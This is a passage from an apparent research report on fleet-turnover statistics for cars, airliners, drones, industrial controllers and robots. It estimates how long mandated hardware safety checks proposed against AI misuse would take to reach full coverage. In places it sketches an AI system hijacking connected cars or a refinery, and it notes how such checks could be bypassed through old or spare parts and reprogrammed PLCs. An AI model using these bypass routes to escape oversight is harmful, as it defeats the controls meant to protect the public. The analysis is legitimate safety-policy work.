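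Those features also benefited buyers. Drivers like rear cameras, and front crash prevention saves them from expensive accidents. A check that stops a machine from carrying out some of its owner's instructions may have no market. Without a mandate, coverage would then stay close to zero permanently, and the six-year figure would badly understate what a law achieves.

Curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the car turns, show that a feature's spread can stall. They were standard on 15 percent of model lines in 2015, but that share then fell for five years. HLDI thinks the spread of curve-adaptive headlights may have slowed because ordinary ones had improved enough to earn top safety ratings without swivelling. It doubts that curve-adaptive ones will ever reach 95 percent.

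A voluntary commitment can spread a safety feature before a law requires it. Twenty carmakers with 99 percent of American sales agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard, and Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance* that all of them met the main deadline. Each said that at least 95 percent of the lighter vehicles it had built in the preceding year had the system. By 2026 they had done the same for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, even though the binding federal rule has still not taken effect.

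The pledge changed production quickly. About 5 percent of American vehicles had automatic emergency braking in 2018, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Experts expected 24 percent to have it by 2023, and 28 percent did. Nearly all new vehicles are now equipped, but the fleet is still not forecast to reach 95 percent until 2045.

### Where the forecasts are weak

HLDI's shorter forecasts have held up better than its longer ones. In an early estimate reported by Automotive Fleet, HLDI expected stability control to reach half the fleet about 20 years after its introduction, which was almost exactly right. It expected the feature to reach 95 percent after 34 years, in about 2029, but moved that date to 2032 in its 2015 study and to 2034 in 2024.

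Lower expected sales growth probably explains part of the slippage. In 2015 HLDI expected new registrations to grow by 2 percent a year, and by 2024 it had cut that to 0.7 percent. In the coverage formula, that change alone delays the 95 percent date by about a year and a half for an 18-year machine starting from zero. The date for rear cameras slipped further, from 2036 to 2040, but the earlier forecast counts cars on which a camera was available, while the later one counts cars that have one. HLDI finds that counting only cars that have a feature delays the halfway point by one to five years, depending on the feature.

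The probit curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so the model spreads the last 5 percent over many years regardless of how quickly the remaining older cars actually leave the road. No feature in HLDI's records has yet reached 100 percent, so there are no data to check this part of the curve against. Collectors who keep old cars may keep any feature from ever reaching 100 percent. HLDI says it aims to estimate when the vast majority of vehicles will have a feature, which is reasonable for accident prevention but less useful to anyone concerned about the vehicles without it.

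The estimates of equipped cars also depend on data from 13 manufacturers. HLDI repeated the analysis, leaving out one manufacturer at a time. Most results barely changed, but a few manufacturers made a larger difference.

HLDI found in earlier work that cars with stability control stay on the road longer than cars without it. It found the same for Hondas and Subarus with effective collision avoidance systems. HLDI warns that these longer lifetimes could slow fleet turnover, but it leaves the effect out of its forecasts because small changes in attrition made little difference to the results.

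The effect should help stability control spread, since cars that have it last longer, but it slows the spread of whatever feature comes next. A car that stability control saves from a wreck in 2027 may still be running in 2040 without a device that became compulsory in 2030. Similarly, a hardware safety check that also protected machines from damage would prolong the life of machines built before the next check was required.

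Coverage figures also count factory-installed features that drivers have switched off. Mueller describes observations of more than 2,000 vehicles that arrived at dealerships in 2023. Emergency braking was on in 93 percent of the vehicles that had it, but lane departure warning was on in only 57 percent of those that had it without automatic steering correction. Strict hardware checks would have no off switch, but these figures suggest how many people might look for a way to disable them.

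### What partial coverage bought

Stability control saved lives before it reached 95 percent of the fleet. NHTSA estimates that it saved 896 lives in 2011, 1,225 in 2012, 1,380 in 2013 and 1,575 in 2014, while its share of the fleet rose from 26 percent to 46.5 percent. That is between 34 and 37 lives a year for each percentage point of coverage, with no sign of a threshold below which the feature was useless. The estimate rose again in 2015, to 1,949.

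NHTSA can't observe a death that didn't happen, so it works backwards from those that did. If stability control prevents a fraction E of fatal single-vehicle crashes, the F deaths that still occur in equipped vehicles are what remains after the prevention, and the number saved is

F × E / (1 − E)

In 2015, 1,411 people died in relevant crashes in passenger cars with standard stability control. NHTSA took E to be 37.8 percent for cars, which gives 857 lives saved. Light trucks are more prone to roll over and benefit more from stability control. They had 861 such deaths and an E of 55.9 percent, which gives another 1,091 lives saved.

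The method uses the same E for every year, which partly explains why the number of lives saved per point of coverage is steady. But the deaths in equipped vehicles are actual counts, and they rose roughly in step with coverage. The estimate is also conservative because it leaves out cars with optional stability control.

About 63 percent of the relevant deaths in 2015 were in older vehicles for which stability control wasn't offered even as an option, although these were only about half of the fleet. Some of that gap is due to the missing feature, and some must be due to other differences between old and new cars, or between their drivers.

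The regulator's latest evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), covers crashes of all severities instead of only fatal ones. Webb used police reports for 2013 to 2015 to compare versions of the same models from just before and just after stability control became standard, choosing models that changed in no other important way. After adjusting for speed and type of vehicle, Webb found that crashes of vehicles with stability control were 47.7 percent less likely to be single-vehicle rollovers.

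The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 16 to 67 percent, and the analysis excluded about half of the vehicles because police hadn't recorded their speed. (The report's summary also gives a reduction of 51.6 percent, but this misreads an odds ratio of 0.516, which means a reduction of 48.4 percent.) The result supports earlier studies' finding that the effect is real, but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

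For accidents like these, the benefit to the whole fleet is roughly coverage multiplied by effectiveness. If stability control prevents 47.7 percent of rollovers in the cars that have it, and 80 percent of cars have it, there should be about 38 percent fewer rollovers than if no cars had it. At 95 percent coverage, there would be about 45 percent fewer. The last few points of coverage add no more benefit than any others, so a regulator concerned with accidents can readily accept that some old cars without the feature will stay on the road for many years.

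A group of driver assistance features, including automatic emergency braking, could prevent 249,400 deaths in the United States from 2021 to 2050, an average of about 8,300 a year. This is the most likely case in a 2023 projection for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motoring association, as summarised by the National Safety Council. The pessimistic estimate is 152,100 deaths prevented and the optimistic one is 298,300. The projection models both the features' spread through the fleet and their effect on crashes.

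Even in the most likely case, annual deaths stay roughly level through 2050 and injuries rise slightly. Without the safety features, casualties would increase more.

Most of the world is further behind. AAAM cites a World Health Organization survey in which only 49 of 172 countries reported a national requirement for stability control, while low- and middle-income countries have 92 percent of road deaths. AAAM also thinks a push to retrofit older cars with the system is unlikely, so countries without a mandate have yet to begin the wait for those cars to be replaced, which began in the United States in 2011.

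### Why an attacker changes the sum

Someone who plans to do harm can choose a car that lacks a safety feature, whereas a driver who skids on ice is in whatever car he owns. Suppose every new car had a check that prevented it from being driven into a crowd, and 95 percent of cars on the road had it. Experian counted 39.8 million used vehicles changing hands in the United States in 2025, more than twice the number of new ones. If used sales had the same mix as the fleet, about two million cars without the check would still be sold every year. An attacker would need only one, and it would probably be cheap because the cars without the check would be the oldest.

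The check would still stop an impulsive attack by someone who already owned a newer car, or by a thief who took the first car he found. Searching for an old car also takes time and may leave a record. But none of these benefits grows in proportion to coverage, and raising coverage from 50 percent to 95 percent might achieve very little against a patient attacker.

An attack on many cars at once is more like the accident case. If an AI system broke into cars over their network connections and tried to crash them, the damage would depend on how many connected cars lacked the check, and would fall as those cars were scrapped. Cars too old to have a network connection could not be attacked this way. Partial coverage could therefore limit a mass attack by software long before it did much to stop one person with a used car.

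## How long do aircraft and drones stay in service?

Airliners last longer than cars and are even better documented, because commercial databases track each aircraft by serial number from manufacture to scrapping. One machine Tegmark and Omohundro imagined was a plane that will not fly into buildings. If a rule required such a check only in new airliners, half the fleet would have it after ten to thirteen years, but 95 percent coverage would take about three decades. Light aircraft would take far longer, and small drones would probably take much less time.

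### How old airliners are when they retire

*Trends in Fleet and Aircraft Retirement* (Jiang, 2015), by a Boeing analyst, gives average retirement ages for the preceding fifteen years, excluding crashed aircraft. Single-aisle passenger jets, such as the Boeing 737, retired at an average of 28 years, and widebody passenger jets, which are larger and have two aisles, at 25. Freighters lasted longer, averaging 38 years for single-aisle aircraft and 31 for widebodies.

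Many of those freighters began as passenger jets. Older 737s (the -300 and -400 models) that were converted to carry cargo were 23 years old on average at conversion, so counting an aircraft as retired when it leaves passenger service may miss fifteen years of flying. Boeing's *Commercial Market Outlook 2026-2045* (2026) forecasts about 2,000 more conversions over the next twenty years. Freighters fly fewer hours per year than passenger jets. *An Analysis of Airplane Retirements* (Jiang, Magill and Murphy, 2006) found that single-aisle freighters and passenger jets had flown nearly the same total hours when they retired, so the extra years add less exposure to accidents than they seem to.

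Few airliners retire young, but after a certain age many retire within a short period. *Lifetime emissions from aircraft under a net-zero carbon budget* (Kumar and Rutherford, 2024) uses survival curves for single-aisle jets, widebodies and large freighters that all fall steeply after about age 20. Jiang and her colleagues plotted curves for four early jets, the Boeing 707 and 727 and the Douglas DC-8 and DC-9, and concluded that each model has a threshold age beyond which retirements speed up. This suggests that airliner retirements follow a steeper curve than the shape-2 curve that fits American cars.

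### Why retirement statistics mislead

By 2012, airlines had retired only 130 aircraft of the Airbus A320 family, at an average age of 18.3 years, according to AIN's *Lessor dampens speculation over airliner economic lives* (2012). That average is very weak evidence of how long an A320 lasts, because the 130 were at most 3 percent of the family and airlines had not yet retired the rest.

A milder form of this bias affects any fleet that has been growing. Aviation News Online's *Avolon publishes white paper on aircraft retirement and storage trends* (2015) reports that the leasing company Avolon found an average retirement age of about 25 years, yet more than half of fleets were still in service beyond that age. Both can be true because growth pulls the average retirement age below the mean lifetime, which is probably a little above 25 years.

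The average retirement age also depends on which aircraft are being retired. It was 28 to 30 years from 1997 to 2008 and later fell to 24.8, according to Aviation Week's *Aircraft retirement age drops again*, partly because airlines were retiring young regional jets that had become uneconomic. That part of the fall doesn't mean that other aircraft, such as the A320, wore out sooner.

Dividing the size of the fleet by yearly retirements worked tolerably for estimating the lifetime of American cars, but it greatly overestimates the lifetime of single-aisle aircraft because their fleet is so young. Jiang and her colleagues found that airlines retired 1.6 percent of these aircraft a year in the early 2000s, which would imply a lifetime of 62 years. The aircraft that retired were 28 years old on average.

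As with cars, resale makes it unclear when an aircraft's service ends. *Decarbonizing Aviation* (Brueckner, Kahn and Nickelsburg, 2024) notes that major American airlines often sell their old planes to start-ups or to carriers in developing countries. The study counts a plane as "retired" when it leaves a major airline, so the retirement date marks the end of that airline's replacement cycle and only sometimes when the plane stops flying.

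Storage figures are harder to interpret because an aircraft can be listed as stored for years before it counts as retired. IATA's *The global commercial aircraft fleet* (2025), a report by the airlines' trade association, uses a database that typically lists a single-aisle jet as stored after 60 idle days and a widebody after 90. An aircraft counts as retired once there is evidence that it has permanently left service, such as a regulatory filing, its dismantling, or at least five years of inactivity. A plane that last flew in 2021 may therefore not be recorded as retired until 2026.

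*Plane insights* (Matthews, Naughton and Griffin, 2026) counted 2,750 stored airliners in mid-2026. Nearly half had been idle for less than a year, often for maintenance or a change of operator. About one in five had been stored for at least five years, and almost none of those will fly again. Planes stored for less than five years average 14 to 16 years old, while those stored for five to ten years average about 26. IATA counted 5,250 stored aircraft a year earlier. The difference is probably in large part because IATA includes regional jets and turboprops, which airlines store more often.

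Most stored planes return to service without the check, so an estimated date of full coverage will be too early if it counts all of them as retired and too late if it counts none of them as retired.

### How fleet models estimate retirements

The crudest way to forecast retirements is to set a fixed limit on age or use. Cirium's *Projection Module*, part of a commercial fleet database, retires a single-aisle passenger jet the day after it passes 25 years, 60,000 flight hours or 48,000 flights, unless the database already holds a retirement date. In the forecast, an airline with an old fleet therefore scraps much of it at once. More than half of planes fly past 25 years, so the rule is unreliable for individual planes.

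Kumar and Rutherford instead apply a survival curve to each year's fleet to estimate how many aircraft retire. They then add enough new aircraft to replace the retired ones and grow the fleet by 3.2 percent a year. This is a pull model, like the coverage formula.

The push model that Viry and colleagues built works in the other direction, from deliveries to retirements:

retirements = last year's fleet − this year's fleet + deliveries

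Suppose airlines had 980 aircraft last year and need 1,000 this year. If they receive 50 new aircraft, they can retire 30 old ones. If they receive only 25, they can retire five, however old the others are.

To select which aircraft retire in their model, Viry and colleagues group the fleet by aircraft model and production year, and give each group a weight for how readily airlines retire those aircraft. The chance that the next retirement comes from a group is its number of aircraft times its weight, divided by the sum of that product across all groups. They don't simply retire the oldest aircraft first because, historically, production took 15 years to switch completely from one generation of engines to the next, while retirements took more than 20 years to make the same switch.

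The push equation can also be used to check any forecast without a survival curve. Boeing expects the world fleet to grow from 27,945 aircraft in 2025 to 50,095 in 2045, with 43,625 deliveries. That means airlines would retire 21,475 aircraft. Even if all of those came from the 2025 fleet, 6,470 aircraft from that fleet, or 23 percent, would still be in service in 2045. If every aircraft delivered from the start of 2026 had a safety check, at most 87 percent of the fleet would have one at the end of 2045.

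Boeing also predicts in *Global Commercial Fleet Will Top 50,000 Airplanes in 20 Years* (2026) that less than 10 percent of previous-generation aircraft will remain by then. This is consistent with the 23 percent because many of today's planes are already of the newest generation, though they would also lack the check.

### The shortage of new aircraft

Airlines are keeping old planes because they can't get enough new ones. Manufacturers cut production during the pandemic and have struggled since with shortages of engines, parts and skilled workers. Boeing and Airbus delivered 403 widebodies in 2019 but only 233 in 2025, according to the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2026). IATA estimated that airlines would receive 10,720 aircraft of all types from 2019 to 2026, compared with 16,004 if deliveries had followed their earlier trend. If a check had become mandatory on new aircraft in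 2019, about a third fewer planes would have been delivered with it over that period than the earlier trend implied.

IATA's measures of the shortage include these 5,284 missing deliveries and 2,397 retirements that airlines would otherwise have made. Under the push equation, these measures are better read together, because some of the missing aircraft would have replaced old ones and the rest would have enlarged the fleet.

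The average aircraft in service or storage is now 15.2 years old, up from about 13 before the pandemic, and airlines are waiting for more than 18,000 new ones, according to Fox's 2026 IATA presentation, *Solving the supply chain issue*. Oliver Wyman's *Global Fleet And MRO Market Forecast 2026-2036* (2026) puts the average age closer to 13, but it counts only aircraft in service and excludes Russia. Fox's *Supply Chain Study Highlights* gives an average age of 12.8 years for passenger aircraft and 19.6 for freighters.

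Retirements have fallen, as the equation predicts. Matthews and colleagues counted 301 in the first half of 2023, 242 in the same period of 2024, 215 in 2025 and 216 in 2026. The average retirement age has risen by almost two years since 2023. The shortage affects young fleets too. Flottau (2026) reports in *China's Fleet Will Continue To Age, IATA Says* that IATA expects China's fleet, once one of the youngest, to keep ageing despite large recent orders.

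There are signs of recovery. Retirements rose 29 percent in the year to October, though Aviation Week's *Aircraft Retirements Climb 29% In 2026, Still Below Historical Norms* (2026) forecasts that the full-year rate will stay low. Deliveries are up, and airlines have brought back many modern jets that had been waiting for engine repairs.

Most forecasters still expect the shortage to last into the 2030s. IATA expects a return to normal between 2031 and 2034, which it defines as the order backlog falling back to around 40 percent of the active fleet, from 58 percent in mid-2025. The 2031 date assumes that manufacturers deliver 2,100 aircraft a year while airlines order 1,700. The 2034 date assumes that airlines also order 2,100, so the backlog would not shrink and the ratio of backlog to fleet could fall only if the fleet grew. Oliver Wyman expects retirement ages to return to normal in the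 second half of its 2026–2036 forecast.

Visual Approach's *Aircraft retirements accelerate in Q1 2026 challenging capacity shortfall* (2026) is more optimistic and suggests the shortage of single-aisle jets could end by 2027. The flat count for the first half of the year is some evidence against this forecast, but the later rise in retirements makes it harder to dismiss.

### When airliners would reach 95 percent

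For airliners, a mean lifetime of 26 years and a Weibull shape of 3 are reasonable inputs to the coverage formula. They leave 53 percent of aircraft in use at 25, in line with Avolon's finding. Boeing expects the fleet to grow by 3 percent a year, so the formula needs a term for growth, g:

C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ga) S(a) da ÷ ∫₀^∞ e^(−ga) S(a) da

The extra factor allows for manufacturers having delivered fewer aircraft in earlier years. With these inputs, yearly deliveries come to 5.7 percent of the fleet, almost exactly the average in Boeing's forecast, so the two are at least consistent. The waits in years are as follows.

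| Fleet | 50% coverage | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 13 | 29 | 33 |
| Growing 3% a year | 10 | 25 | 29 |

If every airliner delivered from January 2027 carried the check, 95 percent of the growing fleet would have it by 2056, and 95 percent of the constant fleet by 2060. About 3,400 airliners in the growing fleet would still lack it in 2056. That is roughly one in eight of those flying when the rule began, and few enough for regulators to know where each plane is.

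The estimate of 33 years to reach 95 percent coverage in the constant fleet depends a good deal on the inputs. Using the shape-2 curve for cars would raise it to 41 years. If the recent two-year rise in retirement age became permanent and applied to every aircraft, the estimate would be about 36 years.

The delay also depends on whether the rule covers every new aircraft or only new designs. Manufacturers build a successful design for decades. Viry and colleagues found that the average A320-200 left the factory almost 20 years after the first one, and the average 737-800 almost 14 years after. A rule that exempted already approved designs could allow unchecked planes to keep entering service for many years, and those planes would then stay in use until they retired.

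### Light aircraft and small drones

General aviation, which covers most private and training flights, has much older aircraft. American factories built nearly 18,000 such aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and many of those from the 1970s still fly. The FAA's yearly activity survey counts an aircraft as active if it flew for at least one hour in the year, so the active fleet includes rarely used planes.

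Americans have roughly 200,000 active general aviation aircraft and buy about 2,000 new ones a year. At that pace, a safety check built into new aircraft would reach about one percent more of the fleet each year and take around 50 years to cover half of it. Deliveries of American-made aircraft rose 6.8 percent in 2025, according to an annual review by the FAA (2026), but even if deliveries doubled, covering half the fleet would take about 25 years.

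Because production collapsed, the high average age of light aircraft is a poor guide to how long one built today will last.

Small drones have much shorter lifetimes. Owners crash them, lose them, wear out their batteries or replace them with better models. Consumer drones plausibly last two to five years on average, although this is a guess. If a drone's chance of leaving service is the same every year and the fleet stays the same size, coverage would then reach 95 percent after 6 to 15 years.

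A drone may still work after its owner replaces it. Many replaced drones probably end up in cupboards and need only a charged battery to fly again, so they could remain available for misuse long after their owners stop flying them.

### The part that holds the check

The lifetimes above are for whole aircraft, but a safety check would be a component. Airlines replace an aircraft's avionics, the electronics for navigation, communication and control, several times while the airframe stays in service. Regulators were therefore able to require ADS-B transmitters, which broadcast an aircraft's position, on planes that were already decades old.

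Suppose the check is built into an electronic unit that lasts ten years on average, and every new unit has it. On the shape-2 curve, 95 percent of units would have the check after about 16 years, roughly half the time it would take for the aircraft themselves.

That calculation works only if owners scrap the old units, and aviation has a large market in used parts. The airline SWISS recently dismantled two Airbus A220s less than ten years old and used their engines and components to support the rest of its A220 fleet, according to Fox. If a unit typically served ten years in each of two aircraft, the wait for 95 percent coverage would be 31 years, and replacing avionics would barely shorten it. Scrapping an old airliner could even supply unchecked parts to a newer one, unless the rule also covered replacement parts.

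The check must also be in a part that can block the action. A new navigation display can warn a pilot about a building, but preventing a collision requires control over the signals to the rudder, elevators and engines. On many modern airliners, those signals pass through flight computers, which are harder to redesign and certify than a display. In a typical light aircraft from the 1970s, cables and rods connect the pilot's controls directly to the wings and tail, with no computer in between. Even entirely new avionics would not stop the pilot from steering that plane into a building.

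A small drone has such a computer, the flight controller, which turns commands into motor speeds. But hobbyists buy flight controllers separately and build drones around them, so someone could combine an old controller that lacks the safety checks with a new frame, motors and batteries.

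## How old are the controllers and robots in factories and utilities?

In factories, as in drones, the computer is usually separate from the motors it runs, so the relevant lifetime is that of the part containing the safety check. According to official American guidance, industrial control components last 10 to 15 years. The closest measurement is about 19 years, for a category of Japanese electrical equipment. If every new controller had to include a safety check, 95 percent of controllers would probably have one after 16 to 31 years.

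### From command to valve

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that many times a second reads sensors, runs a stored program and adjusts motors, valves and heaters. PLCs replaced banks of relays, which are electrical switches that engineers had to rewire whenever the process changed. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on PLC security, dates the first PLC, the Modicon 084, to 1968.

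A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates many controllers on one site, such as a refinery or a power station. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, describes a supervising computer that sends each local controller a set point, which is a target value such as a temperature. The controller compares the target with its sensor readings and moves a valve until the readings match it. Water companies, pipelines and electricity grids are too spread out for this arrangement, so a control centre typically collects data from remote sites every few seconds or minutes while a controller at each site makes the moment-to-moment adjustments.

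When an operator wants a pump to run faster, the request goes from the control room's server to a PLC, then to a motor drive (the electronics that power the motor), and then to the pump. A check on the server would be easy to install but easy to bypass, because engineers can reach the PLC directly from their programming workstation, and so can anyone who takes over that workstation. A check in the PLC's program would last only until somebody loaded a different program. A check that is hard to remove would have to be in a part of the PLC that users can't rewrite, or further along, in the drive or the pump.

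A check closer to the pump is harder to bypass but receives less information. A drive, for example, receives only a speed command, which doesn't show whether the tank at the other end of the pipe is already full.

Requiring a proof for every movement would probably be too slow in either place, since NIST lists long delays as unacceptable in control systems. A more practical rule would require a proof when somebody loads a new program, and the controller would refuse to run the program without one, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for GPUs. The proof would then have to cover everything the program might do, including its response to a broken sensor, which is much harder than proving that one command is safe.

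### Safety systems that already block actions

Many dangerous plants have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which is hardware that can override the ordinary controller. It consists of sensors, a computer called a logic solver, and valves or switches. When a measurement crosses a preset limit, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, the SIS brings the process to a safe state, often by shutting it down. NIST describes these systems as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. They often work independently of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in that system does not affect them.

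The SIS is the existing system most similar to the proposed check. It applies a rule that people wrote in advance, regardless of who gave the order. If an AI system took over a refinery's control room and tried to burst a vessel, a working SIS would stop it just as it would stop a careless operator.

But an SIS allows everything until a measurement crosses a limit, while the strict proposal blocks everything until somebody proves it safe. Blocking by default suits a DNA synthesizer, which harms nobody by standing idle, but it suits a chemical reactor much less well, because refusing a command can be dangerous. If the check rejected an order to open a cooling valve because the proof arrived late, the reactor could overheat. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, and a check that refused by default would often impair safety.

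The limits in an SIS also cover only the hazards that engineers foresaw. An intruder could stay within those limits and still do harm, for example by making a toxic chemical at a safe pressure.

Safety instrumented systems (SISs) used to rely largely on isolation for protection against tampering. According to NIST, engineers historically kept the SIS physically separate from the rest of the control system, but some modern versions exchange data with it, and a single device may handle both control and safety. This makes it easier to share information but may also give an intruder a route between the two systems. An SIS would be a sensible place to add a stronger check, but existing ones don't provide the check that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

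### How good is the evidence on lifetimes?

The current, third revision of NIST's guide gives a lifetime of three to five years for office computing components and 10 to 15 years, "and sometimes longer", for control components. It cites no data for either range. Its summary table leaves out "sometimes longer", so anyone who copies the table may mistake 15 years for an upper limit.

The range is best read as the judgement of people who know the equipment, and such judgements can be fairly good. Baldwin, Liu and Tanguay (2015), in *An Update on Depreciation Rates for the Canadian Productivity Accounts*, compared how long assets actually lasted with how long surveys had predicted they would last. Statistics Canada, which published the work, calls the two broadly similar. Nomura and Momose (2008), in *Measurement of Depreciation Rates Based on Disposal Asset Data in Japan*, reproduce earlier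 Canadian averages for machinery of 12 years expected and 14 achieved.

Records of actual retirements are better evidence. Nomura and Momose used two Japanese government surveys, for 2005 and 2006, in which firms reported the months they acquired and disposed of each asset. The surveys collected about 260,000 records covering some 600 kinds of asset. To estimate lifetimes, Nomura and Momose kept only the assets that firms bought new and later scrapped, and fitted a Weibull curve to each kind. They call the results preliminary.

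These results have no separate category for PLCs. The closest is switching control equipment and switchboards, with a mean of 19.4 years. That figure is based on only 168 scrapped items, and some of them were probably plain electrical switchgear, which may outlast a computer.

The same survey found that Japanese firms scrapped personal computers after 7.1 years on average, based on 16,488 records. That is well above the three to five years NIST gives for office equipment, which may reflect how soon a typical office upgrades. If NIST's range for control equipment is too low for the same reason, the true mean lifetime of that equipment could well be above 15 years.

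Dutch figures for factory machinery are higher still. Erumban's *Lifetimes of machinery and equipment* linked surveys of the machines in use to annual surveys of the machines that firms discarded. It estimated a mean lifetime of 26 years for machinery and 9 for computers. Statistics Netherlands bases its national accounts on the same two kinds of data, as it explains in *Service lives and discard patterns of capital goods in the manufacturing industry*.

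Nomura and Momose compare national estimates of how long machinery lasts, which range from 14 years in Canada to 35 in an older Dutch study. Two American agencies estimate 18 and 21 years. Machinery surely doesn't wear out twice as fast in Canada as in the Netherlands, so much of this spread must come from differences in method and in what each country counts as machinery. A factory press may also outlast two or three controllers, so the 26-year figure is better evidence about the press than about its controllers.

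Manufacturers' end-of-sale dates are only a rough guide to the age of equipment still in use. If a company sold a model from 1995 to 2020 and promised spare parts until 2030, the units still running in 2030 would be 10 to 35 years old. Such dates show when owners will start to have trouble getting parts, but many owners will keep using the equipment after that.

Internet scans can show that an old model is still in use somewhere. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) examined control devices that anyone could reach online and their known weaknesses. It notes that industrial plants are designed to last for decades and says the communication protocols of any given PLC are highly unlikely to be updated. A scan can't give a mean lifetime because it misses controllers that are behind firewalls or already scrapped. Even when it identifies a model, the unit's age remains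 uncertain, since two units of the same model can be twenty years apart in age.

| Equipment | Mean lifetime in years | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control components | 10–15, sometimes longer | NIST | Judgement, no data cited |
| Switching control equipment and switchboards, Japan | 19.4 | Nomura and Momose | Measured, 168 items |
| Pumps and compressors, Japan | 19.0 | Nomura and Momose | Measured, 2,213 items |
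| Industrial robots, Japan | 12.7 | Nomura and Momose | Measured, 376 items |
| Factory machinery, Netherlands | 26 | *Lifetimes of machinery and equipment* | Measured from stocks and discards |

### Why the official robot count can't reveal how long robots last

Industrial robots seem to offer better data, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes annual figures for installations and robots in use. In September 2026, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reported 5 million robots in use in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Most of these robots are programmable arms. IFR counts the wheeled carts that carry goods around factories separately, as service robots.

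The stock-and-sales calculation that worked for cars appears to work for robots too. Dividing the stock by yearly installations gives about 8 years. Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) gives the previous year's stock as 4,664,000, so 9 percent growth added about 420,000 robots, and roughly 180,000 old ones must have left service. Dividing the stock by those retirements gives about 26 years. The true lifetime should lie between the two, and carefully allowing for growth would put it at about 12 years.

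The 12-year figure doesn't show how long robots last, because IFR assumed it from the start. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains that the Japanese robot association supplies the figure for Japan, but that everywhere else IFR adds up installations from the past 12 years and counts every older robot as retired. Most of the 180,000 "retired" robots are therefore ones that factories installed about 12 years earlier, and many may still be working.

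Müller acknowledges that IFR's 12-year average service life for robots is uncertain. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested the average might be closer to 15 years. German and American tax rules let owners write robots off over 5 or 6 years. Müller considers that too short for a service life because owners can refurbish robots, though he expects some recent low-cost models to last less than 5 years. IFR still uses 12 years because it sees no feasible way to count the robots actually in use.

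If robots last 15 years, the official stock leaves out three years of installations that are still running. At somewhat under 180,000 a year, these would add about half a million robots, or a tenth of the official stock. They would be the oldest robots in the world's factories, and so the last to be replaced by robots with a hardware safety check.

Nomura and Momose estimate, independently of IFR's assumption, that robots last a mean of 12.7 years, with a Weibull shape of 2.45. This suggests that 12 years is a reasonable average, but that it is badly wrong to assume every robot is withdrawn at that age. On the measured curve, 52 percent of robots are still in use after 12 years.

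The estimate leaves out robots that firms resold. Across all asset types in the survey, firms resold about one in seven of the assets they had bought new. Second-hand machinery lasted another 9.6 years on average with its new owner. If robots are similar, including the resold ones might raise the mean by a year or so. The records are also twenty years old and come from one country, so they are a limited guide to the robots that Chinese factories are installing now.

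### Why plants keep old controllers

An owner whose controller has run without trouble for fifteen years has little reason to replace it early, because keeping it costs little and replacing it can stop production. NIST explains that many industrial processes run continuously, that owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that even a momentary stop may be unacceptable. Owners also have to test new equipment exhaustively before they rely on it, and they may have to revalidate the process by showing again that it works as required. For a safety instrumented system (SIS), that includes meeting the international safety standard IEC 61511.

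The program may not transfer easily to a new model either. A 1993 standard made PLC programming languages more uniform, but *SoK* describes the underlying hardware and built-in software as opaque and varied. Plants often run custom applications that usually only the vendor can safely change. Connections can also differ. Siemens's older S7-300, for example, needed an extra module for Ethernet, while the newer S7-1500 has up to four Ethernet ports.

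Often only one vendor supports a controller, and it may withdraw that support if the owner installs another company's security product without approval. This could also discourage owners from putting a protective gateway in front of an old controller. At a utility, the controller may be in a remote pumping station or substation.

Owners can also buy spare parts before a manufacturer stops selling a model. For example, a plant with 100 controllers, of which three fail each year, could run for almost seven years on 20 spares. If the spares date from before a mandate, each replacement puts another controller without the required checks into service. Laws that apply only to new products, as the EU's Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act mostly do, would not cover spares the plant already owns.

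NIST observes that owners improve or expand an existing control system much more often than they design a new one. A plant can therefore contain controllers from several decades.

### How long coverage would take

Reasonable estimates of the mean lifetime of controllers range from 10 to 20 years. If the number of controllers stays constant, the coverage formula gives the following waits in years. The last row uses the curve that Nomura and Momose measured for switching control equipment.

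| Mean lifetime and curve | 50% coverage | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, shape 2 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 15 years, shape 2 | 8 | 20 | 23 |
| 20 years, shape 2 | 11 | 26 | 31 |
| 19.4 years, shape 1.32 | 12 | 34 | 42 |

If every new controller included the check from January 2027, coverage would reach 95 percent in 2042 on the low estimate and 2058 on the high one. On the measured curve, it would reach 95 percent in about 2069, even though the mean lifetime is slightly below 20 years, because a shape parameter as low as 1.32 means that a few units last a very long time. A sample of 168 is too small to estimate the shape parameter reliably, but the later date is a reason to treat 2058 as a high estimate rather than an upper limit.

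Putting the check in the pump instead of the controller would make it harder to avoid but could slow its spread. In the Japanese data, pumps and compressors last 19 years on average and their lifetimes follow a curve very close to shape 2, so 95 percent coverage would take about 30 years. That is nearly twice as long as a check in the controller would take if controllers last only 10 years.

Robots would change over faster, partly because there are more of them every year. IFR's forecasts imply that installations will grow by about 7 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. If that pace continued and robots followed the measured Japanese curve, coverage would reach 95 percent after 15 years, compared with 18 in a fleet of constant size. If the rule had begun at the end of 2025, nearly 700,000 robots would still lack the check after those 15 years, about one in seven of those in use when the rule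 began.

IFR's method would show complete coverage after 12 years because it would count every older robot as retired. On the measured curve, coverage would then be 89 percent, and about 1.2 million robots without the check would still be in use.

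## How long do laboratories keep their instruments?

A leading laboratory may replace an instrument after three years because a better one has come out, and a teaching laboratory may then use the old one for another fifteen. Surveys of research instruments and hospital scanners suggest mean lifetimes of roughly 10 to 15 years, so mandatory checks would reach 95 percent coverage 16 to 23 years after a mandate took effect. Nobody appears to have published a lifetime for DNA synthesizers, the machines that AI safety researchers mention most often. The United States adopted a rule for new synthesizers in November 2026, but it does not apply to those already in laboratories.

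### Research instruments

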